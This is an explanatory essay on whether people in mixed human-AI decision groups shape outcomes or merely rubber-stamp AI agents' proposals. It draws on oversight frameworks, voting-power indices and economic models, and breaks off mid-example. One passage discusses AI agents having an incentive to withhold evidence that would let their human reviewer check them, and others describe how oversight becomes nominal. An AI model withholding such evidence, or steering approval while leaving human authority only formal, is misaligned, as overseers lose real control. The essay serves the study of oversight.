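# Human influence in mixed human-AI reasoning groups: real participation or rubber-stamping

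## What counts as taking part and what counts as rubber-stamping

A mixed human-AI reasoning group, or mixed group, consists of one or more people and one or more AI agents working towards a joint answer or decision. An AI agent is a program, now usually running on a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps without a person spelling out each one. It can look up data, run calculations, write drafts and respond to what other members have written. The members share a workspace, which is a record of messages, evidence, drafts and votes that all of them can read and change. Organisations that set up mixed groups usually keep a person in them, and often give that person the last word. It is an open question whether the person then shapes the group's decision or only approves it, and the usual vocabulary does little to settle it. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object in *Humanwashing*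 that writers use the phrase "human in the loop" to make AI systems sound safe, with too little attention to what the human oversight consists of.

### The analyst and the bus line

In an invented case, a city must decide whether to extend a bus line from its last stop, at a hospital, to a new housing estate two kilometres further on. The transport department gives the question to one analyst and four AI agents. The agents collect passenger counts, estimate costs, read residents' letters and draft three options: a full extension, a service at peak hours only, or no change. The analyst may add evidence, object to a claim, edit a draft or approve it.

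Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested groups roughly like this in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. They recruited 746 people to help split an AI safety budget across four priorities, and compared three procedures. In one, a single participant discussed the budget with four AI agents, each playing a different member of the public, while another agent wrote and revised the draft. The participants' own preferred budgets shifted by 15.4 percentage points on average between the start and the end. Some of that shift may have occurred because people often answer differently when asked the same question twice, but a mixed group can clearly influence its human member as well as be influenced by them. It is harder to tell how much the participants influenced the group because, as Anthis and colleagues concede, changes in the collective outcome are difficult to identify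 in such a simple task.

The workspace matters because much of the thinking may be over by the time the analyst opens it. In *Envisioning Sensemaking in Multi-Human, Multi-Agent Collaborative Knowledge Work*, Guan and Rieh (2026) propose a workspace with several layers, from raw data and excerpts up to hypotheses and finished presentations. New material enters it as a candidate that members can reject, and one agent tracks who contributed what. They report no test of the proposal. They contrast it with current systems, which tend to deliver a ready-made synthesis. Someone who compiles a literature review by hand has to sort the papers, compare the methods and revise the categories along the way, while someone who receives the finished synthesis only has to judge whether it looks plausible. The analyst who finds three polished options waiting for her is in the second position.

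Whether she has a say depends on her *influence*, which is how much the outcome would change if her input were different and everything else stayed the same. Suppose the agents favour the peak-hour service, and she says that their passenger counts come from a school holiday. They rerun the forecast and the group settles on the full extension. Without her remark the city would have got the peak-hour service, so she had a lot of influence. Her *added value* is how much better or worse the outcome is because she took part. If she misread the calendar and the counts came from a normal week, her influence was just as large, but her added value was negative because the city has paid for buses that run half empty.

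A *rubber stamp* is a person whose approval the group requires but who would have approved almost any proposal. The analyst is one if she would have signed the full extension, the peak-hour service and the status quo equally readily. This depends on how she would have responded to proposals the agents never made, so nobody can tell from her approval of a single proposal.

A *bystander* is present in the group, but her input doesn't affect the outcome, whether or not anyone asks for her approval. This can happen even when she works hard. The analyst might write three careful paragraphs about the school holiday and receive a polite acknowledgement from an agent, but the forecast doesn't change. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes the same failure in system design, where a program asks a human a question that calls for real judgment and the rest of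 the computation doesn't use the answer. A department that wants to fix this has to change how the agents handle her input, because telling her to pay more attention won't help.

*Deferral* means adopting the AI's option because the AI favours it, whether out of persuasion, trust or inattention. An analyst who does her own calculations and arrives at the same option agrees with the AI without deferring to it.

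Two further terms concern how she arrives at her view. *Integration* means that she and the agents each form their judgments partly from what the other contributes. *A Beautiful Mind* (Koon, 2025) gives a similar definition for reasoning tools, in which human and AI work on the same task, each can improve the other's performance, and the work goes back and forth in steps. *Independence* is her ability to reach a judgment without the agents' framing or evidence, for instance by pulling the ticket-machine records herself.

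### Gates and switches

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose classifying human involvement by the causal role a person plays while the system is running, rather than by where the person stands in relation to a loop. They define a human as in the loop, or a *gate*, if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that human's contribution. A human is on the loop, or a *switch*, if the process produces decisions by default and the human can prevent, modify or override them. The analyst is a gate if the bus decision waits until she signs it, and a switch if it takes effect on Friday at noon unless she stops it.

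Older classifications tend to blur the difference between approving an action and having a chance to veto it. On the levels-of-automation scale, a computer that acts once the human approves is at level 5, and one that gives the human a limited time to veto is at level 6, which implies that the second is only slightly more automatic. Baum and Laux argue that the human has a different kind of role at each level.

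The gate and switch roles each belong to a particular process, so a person's role depends on where we draw that process's boundaries. In Baum and Laux's example, a self-driving car asks for confirmation before it changes lanes but picks its own detours around traffic, so the driver is a gate for the lane changes and a switch for the route. The analyst might be a gate for the final decision but have no role in choosing which weeks of passenger counts the agents use, even if that choice all but determines the answer. She might also act before the agents start by setting a ceiling on the cost per passenger, which could matter more than anything she does afterwards. Baum and Laux count this as an anticipatory form of the switch role, which limits the range of possible decisions in advance.

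A mandatory sign-off makes the analyst causally necessary for every decision the group issues, and Baum and Laux say explicitly that the sign-off remains a gate however routine it becomes. Yet she may not have shaped the content of any of those decisions. If she signs whatever the agents propose, whether the full extension or no change, the city gets what the agents chose. She is necessary because the group could not issue a decision without her signature, although that situation never arises if she always signs. Whether she is influential depends on a different comparison, between the views she might plausibly have held, and on whether the bus line would have turned out differently under them. The formal measures of influence cover which views to compare and how to weigh them.

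Economists and lawyers distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over what is decided. AI can widen the gap between them without changing anyone's job description. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that a human operator may stay responsible for the final decision while the system redistributes attention and confidence in ways that shape the operator's judgment. Baum and Laux conclude that a person who approves everything without real judgment is not an overseer. They also conclude that a well-prepared switch may protect people better than a perfunctory gate, a difference that European data-protection law and AI law handle in different ways.

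Conversely, a person acting as a switch who watches closely and never intervenes makes no causal difference to any decision that goes through. She still matters because she would have stopped a defective decision, but a colleague who fell asleep at the desk would leave the same record.

Chiodo and colleagues look more closely at the content of decisions, using a tool from computability theory. They model the AI as an oracle machine, a program that at certain points sends a question to an outside source, the oracle, and continues with the answer. Here the oracle is the human. They count a question as a *real query* only if different answers could lead to different outputs, and halting the program does not count as an output. They distinguish three set-ups. Trivial monitoring has no real queries, so the human can only stop the program or let it finish. An endpoint action has exactly one, and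 the human's answer is the output. An involved interaction has several, with no limit set in advance.

In trivial monitoring, the analyst accepts or rejects a single recommendation. In an endpoint action, she chooses among the three options. In an involved interaction, the agents would come back to her repeatedly with questions, such as whether the counts look right or how much weight the hospital's night staff should get. In the theory's terms, an endpoint action is a many-one reduction and an involved interaction is a Turing reduction, and a given oracle can help solve more problems through a Turing reduction. This is their formal argument for consulting the human often. They also warn that many small exchanges can hide superficial engagement, since twenty trivial questions may change the output no more than one would.

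The two papers classify the bare sign-off differently. Baum and Laux treat it as a gate, which puts the analyst "in the loop". Chiodo and colleagues put a human who can only stop the process "on the loop". The first classification depends on whether the department can get a decision without her, and the second on whether the decision can reflect anything she thinks. The second is more useful for judging participation, but her influence also depends on what happens after she refuses. She can only block the plan if a refusal ends it, but if the agents redraft it in light of her reasons, the sign-off becomes more like a conversation, and her refusal can steer the outcome.

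### Two reviewers who both approve 97%

How often someone approves proposals does not show whether they are a rubber stamp. Suppose the agents produce 200 transport proposals in a year and six of them are unsound. A careful analyst studies all 200 and rejects those six. An inattentive analyst also rejects six, but for reasons unrelated to their quality, such as a typo in the title or her mood that morning. Both analysts have an approval rate of 97%, but the inattentive one catches only about 0.2 of the unsound proposals on average, so in most years she approves all six.

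The careful and inattentive analysts' approval rates differ only when the quality of the proposals changes. If 60 of the agents' 200 proposals are unsound in a bad year, the careful analyst approves 70%, while the inattentive one still approves 97%. An approval rate therefore becomes informative once somebody knows, from another source, how good the proposals were. One way to know is to run a planted-error test, which deliberately inserts a known error into the AI's output and records whether the human catches it.

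A trend in a reviewer's approval rate is no easier to interpret than the rate itself. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest tracking whether a reviewer disagrees with an agent less over time, which may indicate growing acquiescence. It may equally mean that the agent has improved, so they also suggest tracking other signals. Attention may be slipping if review time drops while approvals hold steady, or fails to rise when the agents' work becomes more complicated. Another signal is whether the reviewer asks for more information when the stakes go up. These signals are sensible, but recorded review time can include time when the work is open and nobody is reading it. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that such monitoring amounts to workplace surveillance and that a measure stops being useful once people start working to it.

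*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes rubber-stamping mainly to volume. It treats approval of each decision as the strongest form of control, but one that weakens as decisions accumulate. Its remedies include requiring reviewers to document their reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing, and auditing a sample of agreements. Most organisations ask for reasons only when someone objects, which makes it easier to agree and leaves no record of how the reviewer reached that decision. A written reason is better evidence of participation than a ticked box, but it is still weak evidence if the analyst can paste it from the agents' own summary.

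A person who approves everything can still have a lot of influence. Suppose the analyst has rejected every plan that cuts the night service to the hospital, and the drafting agent has stopped proposing such cuts. She now approves every plan. Her earlier objections still limit what the agent proposes, but anyone who only counted her approvals would conclude that she was rubber-stamping.

### Thinking with the agents and thinking through them

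The second dimension of Baum and Laux's scheme, after causal role, is how the human's judgment comes about. They treat it separately because two people in the same causal position can think in very different ways. In *complementary* arrangements, the human and the system each reach a view and then coordinate, as in their example of a judge who weighs a risk score alongside her own legal reasoning and her impression of the case. In *hybrid* arrangements, the human thinks using the system's representations. Under their proposed counterfactual test, an arrangement is complementary if the person could, in principle, have formed the same judgment by independent means, and hybrid if the judgment could not have had the same content without the system. There are many degrees between the two.

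Either kind of thinking can go with either causal role. The judge is a gate who thinks independently. An operator who watches warehouse robots on a dashboard and steps in based on her own assessment is a switch who also thinks independently. The two hybrid cases are the interesting ones here.

The first is a surgeon who operates with an augmented-reality overlay. The system merges earlier scans, live sensor data and AI classifications of tissue into her field of view. She is a gate, because the operation can't proceed unless she acts. The whole benefit of the device is that it shows her tissue boundaries and risk zones she could not see otherwise. This also means that if the AI misclassifies a patch of tissue, the error appears as part of what she sees, and she has no second view of the same tissue to check it against.

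The second case is a clinician who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care. The system monitors patients and raises alerts by itself, and she can override its priorities or adjust its thresholds, which makes her a switch. Over a long period of use, the system's predictive models have reshaped her sense of what a dangerous course looks like. Baum and Laux stress that this influence persists even when she overrules an alert. They call the arrangement precarious because effective oversight requires judgment that is at least partly independent of the system, and hybrid thinking erodes that independence. Both cases are illustrations and don't draw on measurements of real surgeons or clinicians, but the same mechanism could easily apply to the analyst. If she spends a year reading the agents' "accessibility score" for each neighbourhood, she may come to object often and vigorously,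 but always in terms of the score, so her objections will overlook people who can't walk to the stop if the score does.

Hybrid thinking is not quite the same as two-way integration, in which people and agents depend on each other. An analyst may rely on the agents' score to understand the city even though nothing she writes alters their forecasts. She then has the drawbacks of integration without the influence that should come with it.

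In the philosophy of extended cognition, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue in *The extended mind* that a person and an external object can count as one cognitive system when they interact in both directions and jointly govern behaviour. Under their parity principle, a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would readily call it thinking were it inside the head. Their best-known example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he learns in a notebook and looks up a museum's address there. They claim the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so he already had a belief about the address before he looked it up. They see no reason in principle why another thinker, such as a collaborator, could not play the same role as the notebook.

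Clark and Chalmers list four features that help make the notebook part of Otto's mind. He consults it constantly, he can easily get at the information, he automatically endorses what he finds, and he consciously endorsed it at some earlier time, though they are less sure about the fourth. The third feature is awkward for anyone who has to review an AI's work, because a reviewer who automatically endorses that work is rubber-stamping it.

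Heersmink (2014), in *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems*, gives up the search for a sharp boundary and treats integration as a matter of degree along eight dimensions:

- information flow, which may run one way, both ways, or in repeated cycles where each step builds on the last
- reliability of access
- durability of the relationship
- trust in the information
- procedural transparency, or how effortlessly the person operates the resource
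- informational transparency, or how easily the person understands what it presents
- individualization, or how closely the resource fits its user
- transformation, or how far use has changed the person's own skills and ways of thinking, or the resource itself

Heersmink distinguishes explicit trust, which follows a conscious evaluation, from implicit trust, which does not. People trust their own notes implicitly because they wrote them and assume that nobody has tampered with them. He mentions a television commercial in which a parent shops from a list on a phone while a child at home quietly adds things to it. Similarly, the analyst may trust a shared workspace as implicitly as her own notes, although four other members have been writing in it.

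The dimensions also show that only some forms of integration conflict with independence. The analyst can exchange ideas with the agents often and stay independent, and these exchanges are the main way her knowledge gets into the result. Informational transparency should make her a better checker, since she can hardly find fault with a forecast she can't read. Her independence suffers from implicit trust and from the kind of transformation the clinician undergoes. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this transformation is already under way. Drawing on research into automation since the 1980s, they contend that supervising AI systems weakens the skills that supervision needs, and the studies they cite report weaker critical thinking and vigilance after sustained use. Theirs is a position paper, and it responds to critics who say that such effects are modest and will fade as people adapt.

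Several proposals try to keep the exchange between human and AI while protecting the human's judgment. Koon wants tools to be "pre-conclusive", meaning that the AI would lay out evidence for and against the options and leave the conclusion to the human, rather than recommend an option and defend it. Mitchell and colleagues and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* both propose that reviewers commit to a view before they see the machine's. Baum and Laux suggest adding a second overseer at another level of the organisation who does not share the first one's habits. Committing early is the easiest of these for the analyst, but it protects her judgment only if she has some evidence of her own, such as the ticket-machine records or a morning spent at the hospital stop. If everything she knows about the passengers comes from files the agents selected, her estimate will reflect the agents'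 framing even if she writes it down before she opens the draft.

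## Theory: ways to define a person's influence on a joint decision

### Votes and vetoes

The most direct way to measure the analyst's influence is to look at the voting rule. Suppose one of the four agents only drafts, while the other three vote on each proposal together with the analyst. Each agent's vote has a weight of 2, hers has a weight of 1, and a proposal passes if the votes for it weigh at least 4. She has a seventh of the voting weight but no power over the outcome, because the agents' votes for a proposal weigh 0, 2, 4 or 6, and adding 1 never raises a losing total to 4.

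The usual measure here is the Banzhaf index, which, according to *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, depends on the number of ways in which a voter can swing the outcome:

voting power = (combinations of the others' votes in which this member's vote decides) ÷ (all combinations of the others' votes)

For any member, the other three can vote yes or no in eight combinations. The analyst's vote decides the outcome in none of the eight, and each agent's vote decides it in four, so her index is 0 and each agent's is 1/2.

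Real voters have had votes that could never affect a result. In the early European Economic Community, Luxembourg had one vote, every other member had an even number, and a decision needed 12. Numbers and Shapes' *Voting power* points out that Luxembourg could never affect a result, and that it would have gained power if another state with a single vote had joined. The analyst would gain from a human colleague in the same way, since each of them would then decide the result in 3 of 16 combinations. In 1965 the lawyer John Banzhaf used the index to argue against the weighted voting on the board of Nassau County, New York. Lumen Learning's *Weighted Voting* lists 21 votes for the district of North Hempstead and 31, 31 and 28 for the three largest districts. Any two of those three had a majority, and no combination could win without two of them, so North Hempstead's votes could not affect the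 result.

If the analyst is given a veto, she decides the outcome whenever at least two agents vote yes. This happens in four of the eight combinations, so her index rises from 0 to 1/2, while each agent's index falls to 1/4. A related measure, the Shapley-Shubik index, depends on the order in which members lend their support. It gives her a somewhat larger share of the influence, because she completes the winning side in 50% of the possible orders but accounts for 40% of all the swings in the group.

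The calculation treats every combination of votes as equally likely. That's reasonable for judging a voting rule before anyone has voted, but not for describing a group whose agents vote for nearly everything they submit. With such agents, the analyst's veto is decisive almost every time. Under either assumption about the agents' votes, the number describes only her rights under the rule, so it is the same whether she reads each proposal closely or signs them all unread, and it fully counts a veto she never uses.

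### When an uninformed approver should sign

Whether the analyst can make good use of a veto depends on what she knows. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) provides the standard economic model of this problem. In the model, a principal has the right to decide and an agent looks for projects. There are at least three possible projects, which look identical until somebody investigates. The principal learns the value of every project with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. Each can raise their own probability by working harder, but each further increase takes more effort than the last.

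An informed principal picks her own favourite project, which is worth B to her. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how far their interests coincide. The uninformed principal now has three choices:

- She can reject the proposal and do nothing, which is worth 0.
- She can pick some other project blindly. Aghion and Tirole assume that at least one project is bad enough to make this worse than doing nothing.
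- She can accept the proposal, which is worth αB, and that is more than 0.

So she accepts, and Aghion and Tirole write that she "optimally rubber-stamps" the proposal. Her expected payoff is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of becoming informed

and the agent has real authority with probability (1 − E)·e. If the analyst is informed 10% of the time and the agents 90%, the agents have real authority in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases. She decides on her own knowledge in 10%, and in the other 9% nobody knows enough to propose anything. Her formal authority is complete throughout.

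This is the main argument that rubber-stamping can be reasonable, and it gets stronger as the agents improve. Each unit increase in the principal's probability of being informed is worth (1 − αe)·B to the principal. With α at 0.8, that is 0.6B if the agent is informed half the time, but only 0.28B if the agent is informed 90% of the time. A sensible analyst therefore studies the proposals less as the agents improve. Aghion and Tirole also give overload and urgency as reasons a principal loses real authority. Their example of urgency is the outside member of a thesis jury who waits for the finished thesis before getting involved and then has little choice but to accept it. An analyst who opens the workspace on the last day is in the same position.

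Aghion and Tirole mostly assume that the agent's favourite option also does the principal some good. Suppose instead that the agents' favourite plan is the one the city wants, worth B, with probability α, and otherwise causes a loss L. Approving is then worth αB − (1 − α)L, so an uninformed analyst should sign only if α is above L ÷ (B + L). If a bad bus line loses four times what a good one brings in, she needs to be more than 80% sure that the agents' choice serves the city. Her best evidence about α comes from the cases she investigated herself, so if she stops investigating, she stops collecting evidence on whether α is high enough to justify approving without investigating.

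Aghion and Tirole address a version of this in a footnote. If one of the plausible projects would harm the principal, and the agent can prove what he knows, she can use her formal authority even when she knows nothing, by refusing to sign until he shows that his proposal isn't the harmful one. For example, an analyst who can't forecast passenger numbers can still insist on seeing the ticket-machine records before she approves anything.

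Agents may have an incentive to withhold the records. In the model, the subordinate lacks formal authority but chooses which facts to pass on. He shares information that makes the principal's own inquiry easier only if he expects to gain from her being better informed. This requires her favourite project to give him a share of his maximum benefit that exceeds his own probability of being informed. An agent who is informed 90% of the time would need her choice to give him more than 90% of his maximum benefit, so the most capable agents have the least reason to help her check. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), an early application of the model to AI, described the opposite danger, that a well-informed human who may intervene weakens the machine's incentive to learn about its surroundings. The human could then even be better off staying uninformed. It's unclear how much of this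 applies to current agents. A language model has no career or perks to protect, and whether it works less hard when it expects a veto depends on its training.

### The price of checking

The argument for deferring doesn't need any conflict of interest, because the cost of checking is enough. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models readers who face a flood of cheaply written papers and can ignore, verify or trust each one. Trusting beats verifying when the expected damage from an error is below the cost of the check:

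(1 − ρ)·D < c

where ρ is the probability that the work is correct, D is the damage if it isn't, and c is the cost of verifying it. The analyst's choice has the same form. If 3% of proposals are unsound and a proper check costs €600 of her time, she should check only where a mistake would cost more than €20,000. If her checks catch only half of the errors, the figure doubles to €40,000. She should plainly check a new bus line, and she can probably sign a change to the Sunday timetable unread.

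The cost c depends on what else needs her attention. Kuhle's main result is that as writing becomes easier, readers can still verify the same number of papers, but the share they verify falls towards zero, and they accept or ignore the rest on reputation alone. An analyst who can check 200 proposals a year checks all of them when the agents write 200 but only a tenth when they write 2,000, even though she is just as diligent. The share rises again if the effort of checking falls faster than the effort of writing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes that the practical goal for code review. A reviewer who skims a change because a missed defect feels remote is weighing the effort of checking against its benefit, so the remedy is to make verification easier than uncritical acceptance.

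A choice that is rational for the analyst may still be bad for the department. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how often to delegate a task to an AI and how hard to check the result. With the paper's default numbers, the worker gets the task right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker's payoff is 8 for success and −6 for failure, and the institution's is 14 and −12. Suppose the effort of doing the task herself lowers her payoff by 2.5 and the institution's by 30% of that amount. She then gets 2.0 from doing the task herself and 3.1 from delegating without checking, so she rationally delegates, even though the institution's payoff falls from 6.75 to 4.9.

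Her behaviour can also change suddenly. For a given level of checking, her payoff in this model is a straight line in the share of work she delegates, so the best share is nearly always all or nothing. A worker who is poor at checking does everything herself if the effort of manual work is set at 1.3, and delegates everything if it is set at 1.5. Better AI also makes checking less attractive, since there are fewer errors to find. With manual effort set at 2.5 and one of the paper's formulas for detecting errors, checking becomes worthwhile at a skill of about 0.18 when the AI is right 65% of the time, but only at 1.25 when it is right 95% of the time. The parameters are invented, but the model shows that vigilance can collapse without any psychological bias, and that a department can't assume the decline will be gradual enough to notice in time.

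Advice can also displace the analyst's own inquiry before she has formed a view. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) examines this problem for people who receive an AI's advice before deciding how much costly investigation to do. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) considers a worker who already has a view. If she wants to be accurate, she follows the AI whenever her confidence in her own answer is no higher than the AI's accuracy. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, she should keep her own answer only if she is more than 85% sure of it. If her employer looks down on people who rely on AI, and this bothers her as much as losing ten points of accuracy, she overrules the AI whenever she is more than 75% sure, which makes her look more independent but worsens her decisions. To apply the rule, she must know how accurate she is, which she can only learn by answering before she sees the AI's answer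 and later finding out which answer was right.

### Changing the person's input

Voting power depends on the rule and real authority on who knows what. To find out whether the analyst's remark about the school holiday made a difference, somebody has to compare the outcome with the remark to the outcome without it. Researchers on causation write do(h) for an intervention that sets a person's input to h, as opposed to waiting until she happens to say h. The influence of saying h rather than h′ is then

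½ × the sum, over all outcomes, of | P(outcome given do(h)) − P(outcome given do(h′)) |

which runs from 0, if the change makes no difference, to 1, if it always changes the result. Suppose the department saves a copy of the workspace and lets the agents finish the job 100 times without the remark and 100 times with it:

| Outcome | Without the remark | With the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Full extension | 20 | 70 |
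| Peak hours only | 70 | 25 |
| No change | 10 | 5 |

The differences are 50, 45 and 5 points, and half their sum is 50 points, so the remark has an influence of 0.5, meaning it changes what the city gets about half the time. This kind of influence is unusually easy to measure in mixed groups because AI agents can restart from a saved state and repeat the same meeting 200 times, which a committee of people can't do. Experiments with human decision-makers more often vary what the AI recommends, so they measure the AI's influence on people instead.

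A person's agreement with a group's decision is weak evidence that she influenced it. Suppose an analyst and several AI agents read the same letters from residents, and her opinion matches the final decision nine times out of ten. The letters alone could explain the match, even if no agent reads her comments. Testing for influence requires changing her comments while keeping the letters the same. If her influence is zero, the decision will not change.

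The result also depends on which inputs we compare. It makes more sense to include only the things she might plausibly say, weighted by how likely she is to say them, because almost anyone would have enormous influence if we included a false announcement that the hospital had closed. Suppose there is a 60% chance that she finds nothing wrong, a 30% chance that she notices the holiday (influence 0.5) and a 10% chance that she raises the night shift (influence 0.2). Her average influence, which describes how much she typically shapes the decision, is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.17. Her maximum influence, which describes how much she could shape it when she has something to say, is 0.5. A person whose job is to catch rare disasters should have a low average and a high maximum.

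By this measure, the careful and the inattentive reviewer who both approve 97% of proposals have identical influence, since changing either one's verdict from yes to no always stops the proposal. What separates them is the information in their verdicts. Mutual information measures how much a verdict reduces uncertainty about the proposal's quality, in bits, where one bit is the answer to a fair yes-or-no question:

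information = uncertainty about quality − uncertainty about quality that remains once we know the verdict

If 3% of proposals are bad, the uncertainty about each one is −0.03 × log₂ 0.03 − 0.97 × log₂ 0.97, or about 0.19 bits. A reviewer who rejects exactly the bad ones removes all of that uncertainty, conveying 0.19 bits per decision. A reviewer who rejects 3% at random conveys nothing. A reviewer who catches four of the six bad proposals in a batch of 200 and wrongly rejects two good ones conveys about 0.09 bits per decision, less than half the maximum, even though she finds two thirds of the bad proposals.

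These numbers are small even for a perfect reviewer, because most proposals are fine and her approval of a fine one is unsurprising. They also don't reflect the stakes, since a bad timetable counts the same as a bad tunnel. A person can also have influence without information, like the random reviewer, or information without influence, like the analyst whose careful objections go unread.

### What the person knows that the agents don't

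A reviewer can convey the full 0.19 bits and still be superfluous, if she gets her verdicts from a warning light that the agents could have read themselves. The relevant quantity is what she adds to the information the group already has. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the value of a signal as the most it could reduce expected loss if someone used it perfectly. They use this to work out what an AI adds to a person's knowledge. With the roles swapped, what the person adds is

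v(H | A) = v(H, A) − v(A)

where A is the AI's information and H is hers. When the loss is the logarithmic penalty that statisticians use to score probability forecasts of a yes-or-no event, the value of a signal is exactly its mutual information, so the bits above are a special case.

This test is strict enough that even a person who predicts better than chance can add nothing. Suppose a bus line is equally likely to succeed or fail, the agents predict correctly 80% of the time, and the analyst does so 70% of the time, with independent errors. If the agents say yes and she says no, the odds are still 4 × 3/7, or about 1.7 to 1, in the agents' favour. The best policy is therefore to follow the agents every time, so her vote adds no value and accuracy stays at 80%.

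Now suppose she is right 95% of the time in the tenth of cases where she has local knowledge, such as the date of the school holiday, and about 67% of the time otherwise. Her average is still 70%. If the group follows her in those cases and the agents in the rest, its accuracy rises to 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 95% = 81.5%. The gain comes entirely from the cases she knows unusually well, and the group can get it only if she says how sure she is and the workspace records that along with her yes or no.

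Two sources can also be much more useful together than separately. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy patients. A warning from only one of them means a 6.5% chance of disease, which is too low to justify treatment. If their errors are independent, a warning from both means an 83.1% chance.

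*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to decisions that people have already made. It treats a person's decisions as a signal and measures how much better an ideal decision-maker would do with that signal and the AI's predictions than with the predictions alone. The method can also be used to look for available information that neither the person nor the AI used. The data came from an earlier experiment in which people judged whether videos were deepfakes, saw the prediction of a computer model that was right 65% of the time, and could then revise their answers.

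Of seven visible features, a flickering face was the one the AI used best and the participants used worst. Showing participants the AI's prediction, which already took the flicker into account, closed only part of the gap. For the bus-line group, this suggests checking which facts still help predict a line's success once the analyst's and the agents' decisions are known. If the hospital's shift times do, somebody is overlooking them. The method needs many past decisions with known outcomes, which a city that builds one bus line every few years doesn't have.

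All of these values assume ideal use, and real people fall short of it. Amin and colleagues prove that, for common ways of scoring errors such as squared error, a person's gain from AI advice equals the value of the information the AI adds minus a penalty for using it badly. The mistake they study most closely is correlation neglect, in which a person treats the AI's advice as independent confirmation when it rests partly on evidence she has already seen. If the analyst has read the residents' letters and the agents' forecast relies on the same letters, she counts them twice.

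How much harm this does depends on the overlap, the share of the AI's information that she already had. Below one half, she always does better with the AI than without it. Above one half, a weak AI makes her do worse. In an example with an overlap of 67%, where her own evidence is as precise as what everyone knew beforehand, advice harms her until the AI's evidence is about 68% as precise as hers. Once it is 10% more precise than hers, the AI does better alone than she does with its help. Working together beats both only in the narrow range between these two points, and above an overlap of 75% that range disappears. A person who combined the evidence perfectly would never do worse with the advice, so in this model a human's added value is negative only when the person combines the evidence imperfectly. Whether real mixed groups beat their best member has to be measured.

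### Reviewers who copy the same AI

A department may appoint several reviewers in case one is inattentive. If five reviewers each judge a proposal correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, their majority is right 84% of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem says that a majority of independent, better-than-chance voters becomes more reliable as the group grows. But if all five reviewers copy the same AI, which is also right 70% of the time, their majority is right only 70% of the time, because their five votes carry no more evidence than one.

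Partial copying falls in between. If each reviewer copies the AI on a random half of the proposals and otherwise thinks for herself, the majority is right 75% of the time. A rough guide to how many independent votes are left is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of reviewers and r is the correlation between any two of their votes. Copying half the time gives a correlation of 0.25, so five reviewers are worth 2.5. Each one has kept half of her independence as an individual, but the panel has lost most of its advantage over a single reviewer.

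Karge, Ferguson and colleagues, in *When AI Influence Helps or Hurts*, work out when a panel survives this. Each member first picks the option she thinks is correct, then sees the AI's choice, and copies it with probability π. The option with the most votes wins, and the AI itself has no vote. Let Δ be the panel's original margin, meaning how much more likely an average member is to pick the right option than any particular wrong one. The right option still tends to win, even when the AI backs a rival, as long as

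(1 − π)·Δ − π > 0

With a margin of 0.3, the members can copy the AI's answer up to 23% of the time. If they copy more often, a wrong answer from the AI can outweigh their own judgment and become the panel's answer.

Copying can also help. Karge and colleagues guarantee that a panel of 50 people choosing among three options, with a margin of 0.3, finds the right answer at least 78.9% of the time without AI. If the members copy an AI in only 5% of cases and that AI is right 80% of the time, the guarantee rises to 82.7%. Their companion paper, *First Steps Towards Human-AI Ranking Aggregation*, considers an AI that is right only 20% of the time. If the members copy it in 10% of cases, the guarantee falls to 15.9%.

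That collapse exaggerates the harm. The figures are guaranteed minimums, not predictions, and Karge and colleagues acknowledge that the companion paper's formula assumes the worst case for the AI, so copying lowers the guarantee even if the AI is always right. With the other paper's sharper formula, and the AI's mistakes split evenly between the two wrong options, the same panel's guarantee is about 47%, still far below 78.9%. Both papers assume that the AI's mistakes are independent of the humans' and that members revise their answers without talking to one another, neither of which is reliably true of real panels.

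Kuhle reaches a related result for large groups without assuming that copying is random. If a share s of the contributions repeats one AI's answer, and the rest are independently correct with probability q, the majority is wrong whenever the AI is wrong, once s exceeds 1 − 1/(2q). If independent reviewers are right 70% of the time, this happens when about 29% of the panel copies the AI, even though everyone else does honest work. Using several AI systems doesn't fully solve this. Kuhle cites a comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues (2025), in which, on one leaderboard, two models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. The three agents voting on the bus line therefore probably amount to fewer than three independent voters.

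### Who writes the menu

In all the calculations so far, the options were set before anyone voted. In a mixed group, the agents usually propose them. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to this case and argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers still give final approval.

Suppose there are ten workable ways to serve the new housing estate, including a minibus on request and a diversion of another line, and the agents present three. Singling out one plan among ten takes log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. The agents settle 1.7 bits by narrowing the ten plans to three, and the analyst settles the remaining 1.6 by choosing among those. By this crude count, she makes slightly less than half of the decision, even if she chooses carefully and the agents accept whatever she picks. If the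 minibus is the best plan and the agents leave it out, she can't choose it.

Whoever arranges the premises has a similar power. Let the analyst and two agents agree that the city should extend the line only if demand is sufficient and the cost is acceptable:

| | Is demand sufficient? | Is the cost acceptable? | Extend the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 1 | No | Yes | No |
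| Agent 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

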